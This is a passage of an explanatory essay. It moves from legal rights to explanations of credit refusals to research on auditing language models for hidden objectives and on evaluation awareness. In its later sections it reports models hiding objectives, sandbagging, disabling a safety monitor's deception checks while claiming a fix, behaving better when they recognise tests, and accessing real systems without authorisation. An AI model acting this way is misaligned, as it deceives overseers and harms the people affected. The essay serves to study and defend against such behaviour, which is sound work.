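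People can also have a good complaint about a refusal that counts as correct in the statistics. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because it mixed up their file with that of someone with unpaid debts. If the applicant then loses their job and couldn't have repaid the loan, the refusal looks like a good prediction, even though the lender based it on somebody else's record.

Other complaints need performance evidence. A woman who suspects that a lender treats women unfairly might not be able to tell from a truthful explanation of her own refusal. Even if the model doesn't use sex as an input, it may use something that differs between men and women, such as gaps in employment. She or a regulator would have to compare refusals and errors across many applicants to see a pattern.

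### Principal reasons under US law

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. This duty applies whether a loan officer or an algorithm made the decision. Stating only that the applicant's score was too low is not specific enough.

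The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, later concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The law firm Greenberg Traurig took this to mean that the agency would not accept a generic statement about failing the lender's own standards. A second circular, in 2023, dealt with the checklist of common reasons on the agency's sample forms. DS News reported that lenders could not just tick boxes if the result failed to tell people accurately why they had been turned down.

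The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons and have no exception for complex models, but the agency's written statement that an opaque algorithm is no excuse for failing to give them is no longer in effect. Applicants may also get less help from the agency, which has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

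Applicants can also learn less from the reasons American lenders give than from the explanation the Court of Justice described. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how or why it counted against the applicant.

### A refusal worked through

The same commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons when a lender uses a score. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other the average for all applicants.

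The invented lender below approves anyone with at least 60 points. Income earns one point for every $100 a month.

| Factor | Applicant's record | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | $1,800 a month | 18 | 23 | 31 |
| **Missed payments** | 2 | 7 | 16 | 18 |
| **Time in current job** | 3 years | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| **Share of credit limit in use** | 20% | 20 | 13 | 15 |
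| **Total** | | 55 | 61 | 76 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 9 points short on missed payments and 5 short on income, so missed payments are the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the same applicant is 13 points short on income and 11 on missed payments, so income is the main reason. Both answers are true because the comparison groups differ. A lender that lists two reasons will name the same two either way.

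A counterfactual doesn't depend on an average. The applicant needed five more points, so an income of $2,300 would have been enough. Suppose the applicant really earns $2,800 and a clerk typed a 1 instead of a 2. The correct total is 65, so the typing error alone caused the refusal. If the applicant really earned $2,000, the record would still be wrong, but correcting it would raise the total only to 57.

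The applicant has to see the income the lender recorded to discover the error. "Your income was too low" sounds believable to somebody who doesn't know the lender has the wrong figure. The Court of Justice treats access to one's own data as separate from the right to an explanation, and people who contest a refusal will often need both.

### Articles 14 and 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. If a person asks, the bank or other organisation using an AI system must explain what role the system played in a decision about them and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only if the system belongs to one of the high-risk categories in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental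 rights.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. Article 86 could help an applicant whose loan officer made the decision after considering an AI's advice, since the GDPR right might not cover a decision that wasn't fully automated. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc before the Act's adoption questions how much Article 86 adds to the GDPR, but says it is still likely to be useful.

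How much a bank would have to explain is open to argument. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that the standard from CK's case should also apply to Article 86. But a bank could argue that explaining the "main elements" of a decision requires less than explaining the procedure and principles behind it. BEUC also wants organisations to explain important decisions without being asked.

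Article 14 is meant to help the people who oversee high-risk systems, and it requires developers to design those systems so that humans can oversee them effectively. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises it, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Performance evidence helps with much of this. For example, a loan officer can learn a system's limits from its error rates for different kinds of applicants.

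The two articles work together when somebody contests a decision. If an applicant shows that the recorded income is wrong, a loan officer has to be able and willing to overrule the score. The explanation is useless if the officer simply follows the system again. This is a realistic concern. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, though loan officers may behave differently.

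Articles 14 and 86 start to apply on different dates. Article 14 and the other rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 86 is in a different chapter. The amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, makes no exception for that chapter, so Article 86 still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026.

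For 16 months, a bank might therefore have to explain a system that its developer doesn't yet have to design for human oversight. But few people may benefit from Article 86 during that time, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also postponed. The Act also generally won't apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities have to comply by August 2030. Read literally, this exemption covers Article 86, so people refused credit by a private lender's existing model may have to rely on the GDPR for years.

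### Unfaithful, conflicting and exploitable reasons

The reasons a lender gives may not reflect how the model reached its decision. An attribution method might identify missed payments as the main factor when the model relied mostly on the applicant's postcode. The applicant would then contest the missed payments and never learn that the use of their postcode was a possible ground for complaint.

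Counterfactuals are less vulnerable to this because people can test them. If a lender says an income of $2,300 would have been enough, an official can enter that figure and see whether the model approves the loan. The lender could also avoid the problem by using an interpretable model, like the one that revealed the asthma error, though the Court doesn't require one. Even a true counterfactual can be selective. If a different postcode would also have led to approval, a lender might mention only income, so an official should test other changes too.

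Another difficulty follows from Rudin's observation that many models can be about equally accurate. Suppose two models each decide 9,500 of 10,000 applications correctly. If they make their 500 errors on different people, they disagree about 1,000 applicants. Even when both refuse the same person, one might do so for missed payments and the other for too short a time in their job.

This doesn't make the reasons false. People turned down by one loan officer can reasonably ask for that officer's reasons, even if a colleague would have approved the loan. The same goes for the model the lender chose. Still, applicants have some cause to complain if the choice between two equally good models decided their case, and an explanation of the model in use won't show whether it did. To find out, the lender would have to run both models on the same applications and count the disagreements.

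Lenders also worry that applicants will exploit what they learn. Somebody who knows that low credit use earns points could move a debt elsewhere for a week and raise their score without becoming more likely to repay. People who pooled enough counterfactual explanations could work out how a simple score assigns most of its points.

The risk of manipulation depends on the factor. An applicant who starts paying bills on time to earn points becomes a better customer, and a lender can check income against payslips. An easily manipulated factor is a weak measure of credit risk even if it is kept secret, since some applicants will guess how it works. The reasons for one refusal also reveal much less than the whole formula, and a company that fears for its trade secrets can ask the authority or court to limit what it discloses.

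### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

The legal argument for explanations is better developed than the evidence that they work. The experiments on AI advice didn't test whether people can find and correct errors in decisions about themselves. BEUC's paper relies on case law and reports no such tests. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." This is a good reason to think people need information, but they may need more than that to get errors corrected.

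CK's case shows how hard it can be to use the right. More than five years after winning in the federal court, she was still trying to enforce the ruling, over a contract worth €120 a year. Most people would give up much sooner or never start. The Court of Justice of the European Union still could not settle her dispute. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), points out that this was up to the court in Vienna.

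Researchers could compare different kinds of explanation in a fairly inexpensive experiment. They could show participants invented refusals, some of them due to a wrong figure in the file, and randomly vary whether the refusal letter gives the lender's accuracy, the main reasons, a counterfactual, or a counterfactual alongside the recorded data. They could then count how many participants found the error and how many contested a refusal that involved no error. The last kind of letter should be best at revealing a wrong income, because it shows the recorded income next to the income that would have been enough.

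## Audits of language models with planted objectives

Researchers can also test audits of language models by planting a known fault and counting how many auditors find it. Here the fault is an objective that the model's developers never intended, and the auditors examine the whole model before its release. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to a corporate spy who does good work while secretly pursuing power and influence. A model's good test results may reveal as little about its objective as the spy's good work reveals about the spy's loyalty.

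### A model that exploited its grader

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human ratings. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them. To produce a chatbot that does this, Marks and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents, such as company memos and research abstracts, that described 52 errors reward models supposedly make. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

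The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. It also began to exploit the other five, which had appeared only in the documents. When a prompt included a news article about a new error, the model sometimes exploited that one too. The researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, because 47 separate habits would not have carried over to errors it had not been trained to exploit. This evidence came from the model's behaviour, but only someone who already suspected the objective would have known to run these tests. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective when questioned.

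### Four teams and what they could see

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. They had to explain its odd habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the reward model errors and identify more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours until discovery |
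|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Internal feature that led to the invented documents | 1.5 |
| **2** | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Strange answers, then an internal feature | 31 |
| **3** | Weights and training data | Strange answers, then a search of the data | 10 |
| **4** | Chat only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates a model's internal activity into a small number of active "features", chosen from a list that may contain a million. Each feature tends to correspond to a recognisable topic or pattern. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the training texts on which it is most active.

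One researcher on Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the most active features. After almost 200, the researcher found one whose example texts were the invented documents.

Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits. It also wrote the opening words of the model's answers and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. When it put the habits it had found into a single prompt, the eighth most active feature led the team to the documents.

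Team 3 agreed not to use sparse autoencoders. It prefilled hundreds of answers with the start of a secret note about what not to mention, and some of the continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when its search for Carlos Mendoza, a fictional name that the AI-written documents happened to reuse, succeeded. A real audit couldn't count on such luck, but the planned search would also have worked.

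Team 4 came from outside Anthropic and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Its members noticed strange habits but couldn't rule out that somebody had trained the model to have each one. Access to the training data would have helped them rule this out, because the data contained no examples of some of the habits. The team could in principle have succeeded without it, since the model would describe the Oxford study in detail if asked, but they didn't know the study existed.

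### How much the internal analysis contributed

Team 3 had the model's weights but in practice only sampled its answers, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the training data. Teams 1 and 2 also needed the data, because they interpreted the crucial feature by reading the texts that activated it. No team had the weights without the data, so the game did not test whether internal analysis could have replaced the data.

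Team 1's speed is weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than it appears, because Marks and colleagues later got the same result with far fewer resources. They used Team 1's sentence as the query in a semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning. The search used a small, freely available model and had no access to the audited model. One of the invented documents ranked twentieth, although only about one text in 10,000 was invented.

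The autoencoders did better when the starting point was less obvious. Searching with an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate, usually failed to find the documents, but the relevant feature could still be active on that example. However, Marks and colleagues already knew the answer when they ran these comparisons, and they concluded that more blind experiments were needed to show whether interpretability helps in practice.

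People can play such a game only once, but AI agents can start afresh many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. These rates may overstate how well the agent would do on other games, because the researchers had also used this one to develop it.

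Chatting with the model may become less useful as concealment improves. Marks and colleagues could still get their model to reveal something about the reward model errors in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about "the assistant". Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and after their concealment training both rates fell to nearly zero. They found an internal feature that was active at the exact words where the model exploited an error, but it was also active on chemistry terms, and nobody tested whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't know the answer.

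The best evidence that internal analysis can replace training data comes from natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into English descriptions that sometimes include invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to agents investigating the original model. These agents identified the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without the documents that had caused the problem. This matters for outside auditors because a company might give them access to a model's internal activity but not to its training data.

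### AuditBench

Auditing a model with a single planted objective provides little evidence about audits in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained each behaviour in two ways, using either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They combined each of these with two ways of training the model not to admit the behaviour, one more effective than the other, which gives four versions of every behaviour.

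The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could chat with the model under audit and usually had one other tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Kind of evidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
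| **None** | Behavioural | 35.5% |
| **Continuing raw text, with a helper model** | Behavioural | 58.0% |
| **Writing the user's messages, with a helper model** | Behavioural | 53.2% |
| **Prefilling answers, with a helper model** | Behavioural | 51.6% |
| **These three techniques without a helper** | Behavioural | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| **Summaries of standard test conversations** | Behavioural | 30.9% |
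| **Steering towards honesty** | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results to the agent. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

Steering changes a model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction. The other white-box tools were a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens shows which words rank as most likely partway through a model's computation. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity. How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model.

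| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confessing | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | Less effective | +6.7 points |
| **Conversations** | Less effective | +0.9 points |
| **Documents** | More effective | −3.5 points |
| **Conversations** | More effective | −3.8 points |

Honesty steering lowers these averages. In the first row, the agent scored 11 points lower with it than with chat alone, which implies that the other four white-box tools averaged about 51%, compared with 40% for chat. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering helped most, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little overall. But even on these models, continuing raw text with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs.

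That technique may owe much of its success to how the researchers planted the behaviours. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour sometimes produces similar documents when it continues a text. The helper tools gave much smaller gains on models that had learned the behaviours from conversations, and those gains largely disappeared when the training against confessing was more effective. On this hardest group, the agent's average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

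Averages also hide cases where one tool made a large difference. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two behavioural tools that had a helper. Other models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, and no white-box tool helped the agent find this. But when the agent had the models write users' messages, they wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies, and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

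A newer method combines both kinds of access. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. An auditor needs the model's weights to attach the adapter, but then only reads the model's answers. In their own comparison on AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. These figures come from a separate set of runs and aren't directly comparable with those in the table. On the rebuilt version of Marks's model, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without it, but it never revealed the objective behind them.

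### When true information does not help

Some AuditBench tools produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder correctly showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Another group grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

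In other runs, the agent ignored a tool or relied on it too much. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. After reading summaries of standard test conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, so it missed behaviours it would normally have found. Honesty steering also added false information, because the steered models often generated confessions to faults they didn't have.

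The agent often had the right clue but didn't reach the right conclusion, much like the clinicians who saw revealing heat maps and still followed a biased model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between clue and conclusion to narrow as agents become more capable. A stronger investigator might have thought to test the programming model for cheating, so AuditBench may underestimate what white-box tools can contribute. Developers who want to rely on such a tool should test it with the auditors who will use it, since a tool that does well on its own may not improve their results.

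### An audit of models trained to sabotage

The AuditBench models were trained not to disclose their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an easier case, with models that sabotaged Anthropic's work but weren't trained to hide it. They used three saboteurs and two benign models, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An automated agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts, each with a score and summary. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

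The researcher classified all five models correctly, with an estimated probability of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. Working alone, the automated agent identified only the most blatant saboteur. Its overall reports on the other two didn't flag them as saboteurs, and the two models' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models.

The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it combined them. Suppose a model behaves badly in 10 of 2,000 conversations. If those 10 score 9 out of 10 for misconduct and the rest score 2, the average is 2.035, barely higher than if every conversation had scored 2. The researcher avoided this problem by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

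In one of the decisive conversations, a user asked a saboteur model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model disabled the monitor's checks for deception and reported that the problem was fixed. In another, a model's written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The researcher also had examples of overt sabotage by all three models, and so didn't have to trust such statements.

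The researcher missed some evidence during the game. For example, when given the start of a sentence about its next deployment, one saboteur continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic. One of the benign models also looked suspicious because it had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The researcher looked for further examples of clear sabotage by that model and found none.

All of the decisive evidence was behavioural, so auditors may not need internal analysis to catch a model that sometimes commits obvious sabotage, if someone reads the right transcripts. The researcher knew that each model was either a saboteur or benign, which made the test easier than a real audit. But the benign models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic had released, which made the saboteurs harder to identify. Scores alone would have distinguished all three saboteurs from the released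 Sonnet 4.5.

Treutlein and colleagues warn that the result may not extend to models that disguise sabotage as honest mistakes, or that behave well whenever they detect an audit. A single transcript can't show whether a bug was deliberate. Auditors would have to look for patterns across many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated agents do this effectively.

### False alarms and natural objectives

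Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent isn't penalised for making nine wrong guesses alongside a right one. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often an audit would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested this with an AI auditor that read a model's answers and could conclude that the model had no hidden behaviour. Given answers from the ordinary Llama model, which had no planted behaviour, the auditor reached that conclusion only 49% of the time with one prompt and 53% with another.

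Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden objective, and an audit flags six of them along with 45 of the other 90. Of the 51 flagged models, six (12%) have a hidden objective, as do four (8%) of the 49 cleared models. The chance for any model was 10% before the audit, so neither result changes the developer's estimate much. A flag becomes useful when someone follows it up and finds a concrete example, as the researcher did for the three saboteurs but couldn't for the benign model.

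Planted objectives may be easier to find than natural ones. Marks's model learned from documents that explicitly described its objective, and the AuditBench behaviours came from brief, narrow training that may leave unusually clear traces inside a model. An objective that emerged gradually from ordinary training might not appear in any document or correspond to a single feature. Searching the training data would then be less useful, and internal analysis might be too.

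But planted objectives can also be harder to find than natural faults, because the researchers trained these models not to confess. A natural fault might not be concealed, and then asking the model could reveal it. Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in response to more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B model. Only seven passed. An audit of one of the other six may find nothing because the planted behaviour is too weak, rather than because the audit method is poor.

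Internal analysis could be most valuable for faults that look like a lack of ability, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single team tried to identify which of ten models were sandbagging. According to Shenoy and colleagues, none of the ten behavioural and white-box detection methods worked reliably. Sparse autoencoders and some other techniques looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, and the paper itself warns that this is weak evidence that they would have worked in a blind audit.

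Shenoy and colleagues later applied their adapter to two of these models. It reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging. That difference could help an auditor choose which model to examine more closely, but the adapter didn't correctly describe what either sandbagging model was doing.

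## Release decisions for models that recognise tests

In these auditing games, researchers had planted the fault and could check whether the auditors found it. A developer deciding whether to release a new model doesn't know what faults it has and relies mainly on how it behaved in tests. That evidence supports a release only if the model will behave the same way in use, and some models can tell a test from ordinary work. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised that it was taking a benchmark of difficult web searches and decrypted the answers.

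Cheating like this inflates a score for ability. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test is a more serious problem for a release decision. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests. It misbehaves at rate r in the tests it recognises and at rate u in the others. The developer then measures

a · r + (1 − a) · u

but the rate in ordinary use is closer to u. If the model recognises 40% of tests and never misbehaves in those, a measured rate of 0.6% corresponds to a real rate of 1%. Recognition also weakens a clean record. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3%, but if only 600 of them count, the limit rises to 0.5%.

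These corrections are small because they assume the model recognises tests of every kind equally often. If it recognises nearly every test of one behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, even thousands of such tests provide almost no evidence about that behaviour. A developer therefore needs to know how often a model recognises tests, which ones it recognises, and how this changes its behaviour.

### Measuring awareness that a model doesn't state

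Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model in April, has evidence on all of this. The evidence comes from automated audits, which put the model through invented scenarios with simulated users.

The researchers first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. An AI judge then marked every response stating that the model might be in a test. To find unstated awareness, the researchers used the half of a natural language autoencoder that turns internal activity into English. They applied it at the marker that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its upcoming response. If the English text described something like a simulated safety evaluation and the response didn't mention one, they counted the response as showing unstated awareness.

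The model showed no awareness of being tested in 83.0% of its turns and showed awareness in 7.6%, mostly without stating it. The other 9.4% were ambiguous. Unstated awareness appeared in 28.7% of whole conversations, a higher share because a conversation counts if even one turn shows it.

For comparison, the researchers examined 465 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for programming. Seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed test awareness, and the model never stated it. The model was therefore responding to something about the audits, though Anthropic notes that the model might also mistake higher-stakes real work for a test.

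The model was especially likely to recognise a test when it faced shutdown, had a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes situation, or came across unethical or dangerous information during a routine task. Developers particularly need reliable evidence about these situations, because a failure there could do the most damage. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these scenarios and in others. But the scenarios place different demands on the model, so this comparison can't show how it would have behaved if it hadn't recognised the tests.

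In one audit, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal online marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its written reasoning was about the danger of nuclear proliferation. But the autoencoder's text described a safety evaluation in which a user was becoming more manipulative. Someone reading only the transcript would see a principled refusal and have no reason to ask whether the model would also refuse a real buyer.

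The 7.6% figure is uncertain because it depends on the autoencoder alone, whose output sometimes includes false details. Anthropic also built a probe, a simpler detector that compares internal activity on prompts that mention a test with activity on matching prompts that don't. The probe was noisy, and its results agreed only weakly with the autoencoder's. Both tools flagged the uranium conversation, which makes that case more convincing.

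### Suppressing the awareness

Finding a representation of a test inside a model doesn't show that it affects what the model does. To find out, Anthropic's researchers suppressed such representations and ran the audits again. They used three of them, which they derived from pairs of prompts:

- an agent recognising that it is being tested, or not recognising it
- outputs that somebody is monitoring, or that nobody is
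- an agent behaving differently when observed, or behaving the same

The researchers subtracted the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on the other to get a direction, then pushed the model's activity away from that direction while it worked. They pushed about as hard as they could without making its outputs strange. As a control, they also pushed along directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

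Suppressing each of the three directions made the model mention less often that it was being tested and misbehave moderately more. The effect depended on the type of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Change when researchers suppressed test awareness |
|---|---|
| **Helping a user with harmful requests** | Largest increase |
| **Following harmful instructions from an operator** | Smaller increase |
| **Deceiving users without being asked to** | Small increase, with no transcript above 4 out of 10 |
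| **Seeking power or protecting itself** | Little change |

Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any suppression. This is fairly reassuring, since if the model had behaved well mostly because it recognised the test, suppression should have increased its misbehaviour more, particularly deception.

The experiment has limits. Anthropic ran it on an early version of the model, with slightly different scenarios from those in the main audit. The true effect could be larger, because suppression reduced awareness of tests without removing it. It could also be smaller, because suppressing the idea of a test might make the model less suspicious in general, and a request for help with something harmful is suspicious whether or not it is a test. That would explain why helping with harmful requests increased most.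 The control, a direction based on trains, can't rule this out. A better control would reduce suspicion of users without affecting awareness of tests.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same three directions. The effect on deception and on omitting important information was slightly larger than in earlier models, though still modest.

### Later measurements

For Opus 5 and later models, Anthropic gave the autoencoder to an AI investigator, which reads a transcript and looks for places where the model's internal activity doesn't match what it wrote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports what the investigator found in transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. In some, the model recognised a test, didn't mention it and behaved well.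 In others, it apparently took the situation to be staged to test whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Recognising a test therefore doesn't always make a model behave better.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which has the latest figures. An AI judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test seemed to have shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which is a share of turns and doesn't require any effect on the model's choices.

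As cheema points out, the card gives little indication of whether these choices were better or worse than those the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. Test results could still be trustworthy with a 43% share if recognition changed only harmless details, such as the wording of a refusal. The Mythos Preview card was more useful here because its suppression experiment at least gave the direction and rough size of the effect.

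An outside test suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when peralice added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

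The result is tentative, since peralice tested one line in one environment over a couple of days. It still affects how to read peralice's finding that, across a whole benchmark of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Fable 5.2 may be more honest, or it may be better at recognising the temptations as tests. It did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws.

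### Effects on risk ratings and releases

Anthropic rates the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour their developers didn't intend. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives the rating for Fable 5, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the latest rating.

| Model | Evidence of test awareness | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
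| **Mythos Preview, April 2026** | 7.6% of audit turns | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| **Opus 5, July 2026** | 32% of audit transcripts | No new concerns beyond Fable 5, rated very low |
| **Mythos 5.1, September 2026** | 35% of audit transcripts | Low |
| **Mythos 5.2, November 2026** | 43% of audit transcripts | Low |

Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, after incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The change was not based on anything researchers found inside a model.

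Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An outside partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts collected more widely and found no others as serious.

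A separate incident involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

The four simulation incidents raise the opposite of the usual worry about test awareness. A model that wrongly believes its situation is simulated may do things it would avoid if it knew the consequences were real. Anthropic has since added audits for this behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were much less likely than Mythos 5 to take dangerous actions after concluding that a situation was simulated.

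When a newer model behaves better in a test, it is hard to know why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is that newer models are better trained, and the other is that they recognise the evaluation. Either would produce the same good behaviour in the test, so more tests of the same kind can't show which is correct.

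Internal findings didn't decide the releases either. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In November it released Fable 5.2 to all users, although test awareness had shaped more of that model's choices than those of any earlier model measured the same way. The white-box evidence mainly affected how much confidence Anthropic expressed in its behavioural results. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the "low" rating but complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes such judgements by "vibes". No published threshold specifies how much test awareness, or how large an effect from suppressing it, would delay a release or raise a rating.

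METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement, set out in its review of an earlier version, was that test awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and it recommended a deeper investigation.

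### Written reasoning as an explanation

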